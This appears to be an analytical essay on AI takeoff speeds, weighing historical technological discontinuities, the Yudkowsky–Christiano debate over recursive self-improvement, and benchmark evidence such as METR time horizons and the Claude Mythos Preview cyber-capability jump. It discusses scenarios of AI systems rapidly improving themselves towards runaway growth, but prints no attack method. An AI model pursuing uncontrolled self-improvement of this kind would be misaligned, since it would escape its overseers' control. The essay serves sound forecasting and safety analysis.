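Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the jump in explosive power mainly to physics. Even the weakest nuclear source releases about a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as the strongest chemical one. A bomb also needs a critical mass of material to sustain a chain reaction, which seems to rule out weak first versions. A commenter objected that engineers can build weak nuclear bombs, citing the American Davy Crockett, which had the force of about 10 tons of TNT. Another replied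 that the Davy Crockett is much closer to other nuclear weapons in power per unit of weight.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that the chain reaction explains very little of the historical jump in explosive power, though it is usually what people have in mind when they compare AI to nuclear weapons. Chemical explosives rely on chain reactions too. Even if nuclear bombs had gained power gradually between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first detonation in 1945, explosives would still have advanced by around a thousand years' worth of progress each year. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the energy gap between chemical and nuclear reactions. The 7,000-year jump therefore does not support the idea that AI will reach a critical point and then run away.

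### What the large jumps had in common

Some of the ten events happened because steady progress on a different measure crossed a threshold. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But a non-stop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles, so sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed did not count towards the Atlantic record. When a plane had the range in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the record-holding liner.

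Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the missile jump of 1957. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and a ballistic missile has to travel very fast to cross an ocean. Both cases are relevant to AI because research also requires several abilities together. An AI might think much faster than people for years without speeding up research much, because it lacks some other necessary skill. Once it acquired that skill, its speed would suddenly start to matter.

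Other jumps came from projects that pushed one feature far beyond what was useful. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles up, when the earlier record was about one mile, but its payload was small and it could hit only city-sized targets. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, including the less robust ones, while other trends averaged 0.7.

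The study included only two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the neural network that won the contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a trend that had lasted two years. This could mean that even important advances in AI are fairly continuous, or that a jump measured against such a short record is a poor guide to an advance's importance.

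### Reasons to treat AI as an exception

AI Impacts also reviewed eleven arguments that AI is unusually likely to jump as it approaches human level, and found none convincing. It called the base rate of jumps for all technologies "extremely low". At the time, it had verified around five jumps of more than ten years. After the full study, Grace wrote that jumps, including large ones, were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

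Several of the arguments rely on copying, since a developer that has trained one human-level AI can run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of any software. A better audio player spreads to millions of machines but only replaces a slightly worse one. By this reasoning, copying amplifies a jump but doesn't create one. The reply works if companies are already running large numbers of nearly human-level AI researchers when the first fully human-level one appears.

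Another argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so that whoever finds it gains the full capability at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps remain rare. That rarity is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show whether intelligence is one of the exceptions.

The argument from uneven skills deserves more weight than AI Impacts gives it. An AI must be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a human, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. AI Impacts answers that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them, as drivers do with computer navigation. It concedes that this doesn't work for every strength. For example, a driver who still has to steer can't do so at a computer's speed. AI Impacts said it would reconsider if it had missed a pattern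 of such jumps elsewhere, and the later findings about planes and missiles look like examples of that pattern.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the jump from chimpanzees to humans. He and Christiano argued about it at length in September 2021, first in Yudkowsky's section-by-section reply to Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* and then in a live chat. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain machinery of humans, but nowhere near 10 per cent of the impact on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains turned out to be able to build nuclear power plants.

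Evolution adds a limited number of genes to a species at a time. Yudkowsky reasons that if humans gained so many abilities so quickly, some fairly small change to an ape's brain must have brought them all at once. An AI project could come across a similar change. Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, as did the step from chimpanzees to humans, but had no comparable effect on the world. That makes it less likely that brain size alone explains humans' abilities, and more likely that there was some threshold.

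Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which had little to do with doing science or passing on inventions. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at these things, and there was no selection pressure for those changes earlier. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument". Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales jump when it sets one up, but a company that cared about profit would have done so years before.

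AI developers, by contrast, do select for usefulness, so they have strong reasons to look for simple changes that would make their systems much better. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thinks such changes to chimpanzees probably existed, and says the real question is whether we should expect people to miss similar changes to AI.

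Yudkowsky answers that Christiano has explained why evolution took so long to find the change, but that the change still existed and had enormous effects. He accepts that AI training might produce broad ability earlier than evolution did, because it learns shallow patterns from vast amounts of data. But he objects to treating smooth progress as the default whenever a counterexample has unusual causes.

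I think Christiano's reply makes the analogy much weaker evidence about how often such leaps happen, because developers, unlike evolution, have some foresight. But developers can only make improvements they know how to find, so the analogy still supports the possibility that an important one remains undiscovered.

A rival explanation is that much of human success came from culture. AI Impacts doubts that people succeeded because of vastly superior individual minds, and suggests that groups became much more capable through innovations such as language. The timing fits this explanation, since people with essentially modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. Individual ability also depends on culture, since nobody raised without access to other people's knowledge could design a nuclear plant. If culture explains most of the human leap, a somewhat larger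 AI model would not necessarily make a similar one, because current language models already learn from an enormous written record of human culture.

Yudkowsky's position allows for a role for culture. He writes that humans added new mental tools without needing new brains, and mentions writing and science as innovations that made knowledge compound. But the brain had to be general enough to use those tools, and a chimpanzee's is not. A small biological change could have made culture possible, and culture could then have produced most of the visible effects.

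The closest equivalent in AI would be systems that began to build on one another's discoveries, much as the copies of Sable do by sharing a memory. They could pass on knowledge far faster than people can, but they would still have to discover anything not already written down, including the results of new experiments.

The analogy is of little use for estimating speed, because one can get almost any takeoff speed by choosing which stretch of prehistory to convert. Alexander tries an admittedly forced conversion, in which 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955. The seven million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees then correspond to about one year. Yudkowsky instead equates the 10,000 years in which humans went from mediocre self-improvers to builders of AI with perhaps a month. On Alexander's scale, that period would be about twelve hours.

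### Hanson and the 2013 paper

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky began the modern debate on a blog in 2008. As Alexander recounts, Hanson expected the arrival of AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many inventions building on one another over decades or longer. He also expected the first human-like AIs to be computer copies of human brains. Yudkowsky expected AI to reach superintelligence in anywhere from a few hours to a few years, through more computing power and the AI's own contributions.

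Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, so Hanson was probably wrong about the route. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the previous several years had gone even further in his direction than he had expected. He cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players; the language model GPT-3; and AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes. Christiano thought Yudkowsky exaggerated how sharply DeepMind's game programs had broken from the trend. He guessed that progress in Go would look much smoother after accounting for the switch from lone programmers to a large, well-funded team.

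Whoever is right about Go, these cases are evidence only about how sudden and how broad AI's gains can be. Human researchers developed all three systems, so none is an example of an AI improving itself.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to get beyond competing analogies. The paper is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more mental work an AI can do after it puts a given amount into designing faster hardware or better algorithms. For software, r, the returns to research effort, measures essentially the same thing.

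Alexander quotes a thought experiment about Moore's law from the paper. Suppose the researchers who design chips ran a million times as fast as humans, so that they experienced a year every 31 seconds. It would be strange to expect them still to need a year and a half to double the density of transistors. Dividing that time by a million gives 47 seconds, although factories and physical experiments would take much longer in practice.

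The thought experiment is a good argument against assuming that a trend will continue unchanged after the researchers themselves have changed. But it assumes an enormous gain in speed, so it doesn't show whether a modest gain would lead to a larger one. Yudkowsky's evidence on that question included human evolution, which he used to set a lower bound on how much ability can come from investment in a mind. Christiano's objection applies here too, because if evolution was not selecting for technological ability, the growth of technology is a poor measure of the returns on evolution's investment.

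### Mediocre self-improvement before excellent self-improvement

Christiano bases his argument for gradual takeoff on a general claim about technology. If many people are trying to build something, and a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as useful, somebody will probably build the worse version first. He applies this to recursive self-improvement, arguing that an AI that speeds up AI research a little will come before one that speeds it up a lot, which will come before one that speeds it up enormously.

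Growth could still become fast. Christiano expects AI that improves AI to lead to runaway growth, and denies only that this growth will start with a sudden break.

One of Yudkowsky's two main replies is an analogy to a chain reaction, which behaves very differently just above its threshold than just below it. He says mediocre self-improvement may well come first, but it could come five days before excellent self-improvement rather than five years.

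Alexander objects that AI has no equivalent of losing neutrons, so any AI that can keep improving itself, however slowly, has already passed the threshold. He imagines an immortal person with access to their own brain's code who takes a year to raise their IQ by one point. The next point might take longer, because the easiest improvements are gone, or less time, because the person is now slightly smarter.

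The growing difficulty of finding improvements plays something like the role of lost neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction. But when r is close to 1, progress speeds up or slows down only gradually. If r is 1.001, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 0.07 per cent less time than the one before, and if r is 0.999, it takes about 0.07 per cent more. After ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, the doubling time has changed by less than 1 per cent. For a takeoff to arrive within days, r would have to jump well above 1, or each cycle would have to be extremely short already.

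Yudkowsky also replies that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have less than 95 per cent of the ability. Before the Flyer, the Wright brothers built gliders, not powered aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency that used 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

Christiano answers that big jumps happen mainly where few people are working. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research, and expected this to reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. With so much money in the field, competitors would already have found most of the easy gains. This is plausible, but it depends on what counts as the field, because a crowded field can still contain a neglected approach that turns out to matter. In 1903, many people were interested in flight, but far fewer were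 working on powered, heavier-than-air machines.

The AI Impacts study supports a middle position. On average, large, robust jumps produced 14 per cent of all the progress in a trend. That is a minority of progress, even in a sample chosen for jumps, but too much to dismiss.

### The crossover argument

In the 2021 chat, Christiano gave a more specific reason to expect the transition to take around a year instead of weeks. He argued that AI will have been improving at a familiar pace until its contribution to research is about as large as that of humans, so it should still be improving at roughly that pace when it overtakes them. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, and not earlier, when it was doubling them every year.

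Suppose human researchers produce 8 units of progress a year, while AI produces 1 in the first year and doubles its output annually. Total output in successive years is 9, 10, 12, 16, 24 and 40, so annual growth is 11 per cent, then 20, 33, 50 and 67. Growth rises quickly around the fourth year, when AI matches the humans, but without a sudden jump. Feedback would make later growth even faster, and Christiano suggested that successive doublings of research speed might take six months and then three.

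Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the quantities involved. He asked when in hominid history human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He also asked whether a slow human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, would make the predicted doubling impossible. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole research system, including its bottlenecks. He said he would be wrong if such a bottleneck prevented AI from ever doubling that output.

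The example also adds human and AI contributions together, which is its main weakness. If research needs a skill that AI lacks and people can't supply quickly enough, AI's strengths will make little difference until it gains that skill, just as aircraft speed hardly mattered for Atlantic crossings until planes had the range. Christiano expects people to fill most such gaps by working with the AI. In 2021 he predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve steadily, and speed up programming a lot before any takeoff. Such assistants have since become standard tools, which supports his view for programming, though not necessarily for choosing research directions.

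Christiano made one clear exception. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability, and then one day started doing so.

Christiano is also less of a gradualist than his reputation suggests. He has put the probability of fast takeoff at about 30 per cent, by his definition based on one-year and four-year doublings of world output, and the probability of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines at only 10 to 20 per cent. He had meant his definition to require something faster than any historical precedent. When a reader pointed to the early exceptions AI Impacts had found, he agreed that he had been wrong about this, though he doubted the ancient data.

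Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a prediction that would distinguish their views, because both expected fairly steady progress until near the end. They eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies had achieved perfect scores in the contest (*AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). Such a bet could never settle much, because an AI could have won through either steady or sudden progress. If one person thinks an event twice as likely as the other does, seeing it happen only doubles the odds in favour of that person's view.

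### Base rates for a technology that does research

The historical record is most useful for judging whether the next AI model will be a large discontinuity. In the AI Impacts trends, an average of 1.4 per cent of new data points were large, robust jumps. If a new model were a typical data point, its chance of being such a jump would be about 1 in 70, and probably lower because the sample was biased towards jumps. Someone who expects the next model to break sharply from the trend therefore needs specific evidence about that model.

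But years of earlier progress are a strange unit for a field that moves as fast as AI. If software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, as in the estimate Chan and colleagues use, ten years of progress would multiply efficiency by about a hundred million, and AI Impacts would call any smaller jump insubstantial. A two-year jump would multiply efficiency by 40. That could easily carry AI past the automation threshold, yet it would not count as even a moderate discontinuity. The low base rate is therefore compatible with a capability jump large enough to matter.

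What happens after the jump is harder to determine. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them the change coincided with a discontinuity. She suggested that a jump may be a sign of more fast progress to come, but warned that this needed checking. Part of the pattern probably comes from the method. AI Impacts generally keeps using the old rate until two points in a row have exceeded it, so the first points on a steeper path tend to count as jumps.

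A takeoff would also require the rate of progress to keep rising, with each gain making the next one come sooner. After the 1987 superconductor, record temperatures rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41, but that increase alone doesn't show that the rate kept rising. Progress can also stop after a jump. The tallest pyramids went from 62.5 metres to 146.5 in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

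None of the technologies in the study could do research. Some argue that AI is special because it could. AI Impacts replies that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. This is a fair reason for initial scepticism, but AI Impacts did not count feedback loops the way it counted jumps, and few past loops could have replaced nearly all the human labour that drove them. AI Impacts also says the case for AI being special would be strong if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth.

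The size of British warships is the closest example of runaway growth in the data. Extrapolating their growth curve gave infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. In fact, by many measures, no one built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The curve fitted the past well but gave no indication of what would stop the growth, whether the strength of materials, the size of harbours or a lack of customers.

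## How much successive AI models have differed

Scaling laws have so far extrapolated better than the warship curve did. But they predict a model's loss, and the model's score on a particular task can jump even while its loss falls slowly and steadily.

### Smooth loss and sudden scores

Loss is an average over every token that a model predicts, and most tokens have little to do with any given skill. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 tokens are digits in the answers to sums. A model that can't add gives each of the ten possible digits equal probability, so its loss on each of those tokens is ln 10, or about 2.3. A model that adds perfectly has a loss of nearly 0 on them. If the average loss over all text starts at 2, learning to add lowers it by 10 × 2.3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.023. That drop of about 1 per cent would hardly be visible on a graph of loss, but the score on an arithmetic test would rise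 from chance level to full marks.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, lists dozens of sudden gains in ability as models grew. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On a set of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until about 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply. For LaMDA, an early Google model, the rise came at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues also noticed that on some tasks, loss was already improving in models whose scores were still near zero.

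Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the choice of metric. An exact-match test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they instead counted how many symbols would have to change to correct each answer, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

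Tasks with many steps have the same effect. Suppose a task has 50 steps, any error causes failure, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability p^50. Raising p from 90 to 99 per cent raises the completion rate from 0.5 to 60.5 per cent, a 117-fold increase. The gain in accuracy could have been gradual. If each generation halves the error rate per step, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6, the completion rate rises from 0.5 per cent to 8, 28, 53 and 73.

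Schaeffer and colleagues' objection is about whether people could have predicted the leap, which is still real for anyone who needs the whole task done. A company that wants to hand over 50-step experiments gets almost nothing from the 90 per cent model and a great deal from the 99 per cent one. A sudden rise in a task score can therefore be good evidence of a capability jump, and even of AI passing a practical threshold, but it is poor evidence of a discontinuity in the underlying skill. The example is less forgiving than most real work, where a model can often notice an error and fix it.

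The same arithmetic suggests that task length is a better unit than pass rate for comparing models. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the task it completes half the time is ln 0.5 ÷ ln p steps long, which is about 7 steps at 90 per cent accuracy and 69 at 99 per cent. Cutting errors tenfold makes that task about ten times as long. If errors fall at a steady exponential rate, task length also grows exponentially, without the sudden leap that can appear in pass rates.

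### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published models' time horizons since March 2025. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

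A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not the agent, which is usually several times faster on tasks it completes. An agent with that horizon can still fail at two-hour jobs. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so the comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer, not an experienced employee who already knows the code.

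METR originally found that AI models' time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete as measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks and found faster recent growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days among models since 2023 and every 89 days among those since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a rounder figure of four months. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours.

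An increase from 1.5 hours to 12 hours in twelve months is an eightfold gain, or three doublings. At that rate, the time horizon doubles one and a half times in six months, so a model six months newer than its predecessor should have a horizon about 2.8 times as long (2^1.5). A developer could therefore replace a model that handles five-hour tasks with one that handles fourteen-hour tasks while staying on the trend.

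METR's newest measurements extend to much longer tasks. They appear in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. As Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The gain to expect from a model that is six months newer depends a good deal on which estimate one uses:

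| Estimate | Doubling time | On-trend gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 1.9 times |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 times |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 times |
| Anthropic, recent trend | about 4 months | 2.8 times |
| Faisal, from METR's November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 3.2 times |

A new model with four times the horizon of a predecessor released six months earlier would be far ahead of the long-run trend but slightly behind the trend since 2024.

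The fall in doubling time from seven months to four is a real finding, though the time-horizon scale may exaggerate it a little. The statistician William Fithian re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which probably made growth look faster then. But time horizons also doubled about every four months as they rose from 1.5 hours to 12, which is entirely above that range.

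The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for errors in the human task times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change the slope. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. They also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model was the same.

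### Did larger training runs produce leaps?

If scaling up reliably caused sudden gains, one would likely have appeared in 2025. Developers finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and greatly expanded reinforcement learning, the stage in which models attempt problems and learn from their successes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought this might bring eight-hour horizons by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate but had not involved "any very large jumps". The horizon was then doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024.

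That counts against the idea that a big enough training run will automatically produce a leap. It also shows how extra compute can speed up a trend without breaking it. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of the training budget, so developers could increase it much faster than the budget itself. Suppose it takes 1 per cent of training compute and developers double its share with each generation. After six doublings the share is 64 per cent, and a seventh would take it past 100 per cent. Once the share stops rising, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute.

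For this reason, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on METR's January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It hasn't clearly slowed. A doubling every 3.6 months is a little slower than one every 89 days, but METR measured the two rates on different sets of tasks, and the slower rate is still a tenfold gain each year.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a discontinuity among recent models. Anthropic, which announced it in April 2026, described it as a leap in finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. The company considered the model so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

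Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested that description against the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing, into one index. Models' scores on the index had followed a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

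Even the low end of the interval is above the trend, which is evidence of a break in the trend and not just of a good model. A jump of seven months of progress is far too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, but on METR's software tasks, at one doubling every four months, it would multiply the time horizon by about 3.4.

The jump did not happen all at once, either. Epoch AI found scores for two versions of Mythos, one from partway through development and the one Anthropic released to its partners in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some commentators saw nothing special about Mythos. The April version was much stronger. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a step up in a field "already rapidly improving". The gain was largest on simulated attacks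 that require many steps in a row, as one would expect if the model made fewer errors per step.

The evidence is weaker for finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations together recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. These organisations were searching much harder, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the rise may not be due only to a much better model. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

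Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos's main advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This could still save people a lot of time. However, Epoch AI's conclusion means that a new model can be well ahead of the trend in one skill and perhaps on trend in a closely related one.

Mythos was also a larger model. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that it did not break the trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build bigger models was "effectively a trend break". If so, Mythos supports the first step of the takeoff argument better than the 2025 models do, because more scale brought an unusually large gain. It is weaker support for a runaway, because a developer that gains seven months by enlarging its model can repeat this only by enlarging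 the next one too, which takes more hardware.

### Tests without enough hard tasks

The Mythos jump was barely visible on older benchmarks. Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score on two of them, Cybench and CyberGym, and GPT-5.5 was close behind. A benchmark cannot measure how much a model has improved on its predecessor once the model reaches the maximum. The difference became clear only on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

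The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often well below 100 per cent, because some tasks contain mistakes or have no solution. In ExploitGym, a model has to turn each of 898 known flaws into an attack that runs the attacker's own code. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is possible for only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws, so Epoch AI treated 65 per cent as the maximum score. On that assumption, a model that scores 60 per cent has already completed 92 per cent of the solvable tasks and can gain only 5 more percentage points.

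Time horizons become unreliable when a model completes nearly every task. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so METR needs long tasks that the model fails in order to measure it. Without them, the horizon lies beyond the data, and small choices in fitting the curve change the estimate a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones. METR had doubled its stock of tasks lasting eight hours or more to 31, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and the times for the rest were estimates.

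The size of the jump to Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain. Its estimated horizon of about 12 hours was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out only two and a half months earlier. Doubling every four months would have given a factor of 1.5 over that period. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is about the same as Opus 4.5's horizon, and the high end would be a larger jump than any before it in the series. METR later said that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks, which had been used to track seven years of models, could not reliably measure anything above that. The size of the most important jump therefore could not be determined from this test.

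METR's November update adds longer tasks, which raise the ceiling on what it can measure, and tasks that are harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so training has favoured the kinds of task that are easiest to turn into benchmarks. Gains on checkable tasks may therefore overstate gains elsewhere.

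A more basic problem with calling any score a big or small leap is that benchmarks can rank models but have no unit that always represents the same amount of ability, as Lewis (2026) rightly argues in *General capability*. A degree Celsius, by contrast, always represents the same difference in temperature. For some tasks, such as making a scientific breakthrough, any success matters a great deal and a higher success rate adds little. Measuring a jump in months of earlier progress partly avoids the problem, because it only requires estimating when the trend would have reached the same score, though the choice of scale still affects the trend.

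### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real projects that freelancers had been paid to do, and counted how often reviewers judged the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort, had reached 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

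Progress seems to have accelerated much more in percentage points than in odds. The best score rose by less than 19 points in the eleven months or so before Opus 5.5, then by another 20 in the six weeks or so before Fable 5.2. Over the same two periods, the ratio of successes to failures rose tenfold, from 1:39 to about 1:3.8, and then by a factor of about 2.6, to 1:1.4. At the earlier pace, that last gain would have taken between four and five months. Measured in odds, Fable 5.2 is therefore about three months ahead of the earlier pace, rather than a year.

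Even that comparison overstates how sudden the improvement was. Fable belongs to the same class of model as Mythos, which is larger than Opus, and Anthropic had already released the first Fable model in June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Part of the gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 is therefore a difference in size between two product lines sold at the same time. The index also uses a pass mark, so a small improvement could turn several projects that narrowly failed in September into passes in November.

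These objections don't justify dismissing the overall change. Within thirteen months, AI went from failing nearly all of these projects to completing two in five, which is a very large capability gain by ordinary standards. But results on other tests of real work are lower. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, including the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's general index of AI ability. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

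Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from models' scores on another index. Messy work would also shorten horizons even if they grew at the same rate. However, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which is stronger evidence than the gap in length against using the benchmark trend to measure progress towards automated research.

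### What came after the jumps

After an isolated capability jump, later models should be more capable than the old trend predicted but improve no faster than before, whereas after a jump that starts a runaway, the rate of improvement should keep increasing.

Mythos 5, the first successor to Mythos Preview, arrived after two months, and Anthropic described it as only modestly better at cyber tasks. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 16.6 per cent, Mythos Preview 29.2 per cent and Mythos 5 36.7 per cent. Cyber capabilities kept improving without another leap, but one model after two months is too little evidence to show whether progress had returned to its old pace.

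General ability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and by Anthropic's internal version of it. Linear growth on either index corresponds roughly to a constant doubling time for the time horizon. METR used Anthropic's version in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the index.

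Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Only the unreleased models, which METR was allowed to include, make that explanation hard to sustain. A few months of data leave the matter open because a one-time jump and a faster pace look similar at first. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. A jump worth seven months of progress adds about 9 points. Six months later, the index is 16 points above its starting level if there was only a jump, and 15 points above it if the pace doubled instead. After two years, the gains would be 39 and 60 points, far enough apart to distinguish the two cases.

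The two explanations can also both be true. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards. A slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, raised the figure to 1.69. dprkay acknowledges that these are informal fits to a handful of points with wide error bars. They suggest that the jump itself accounts for some of the apparent doubling in pace, but that progress afterwards was still faster than before.

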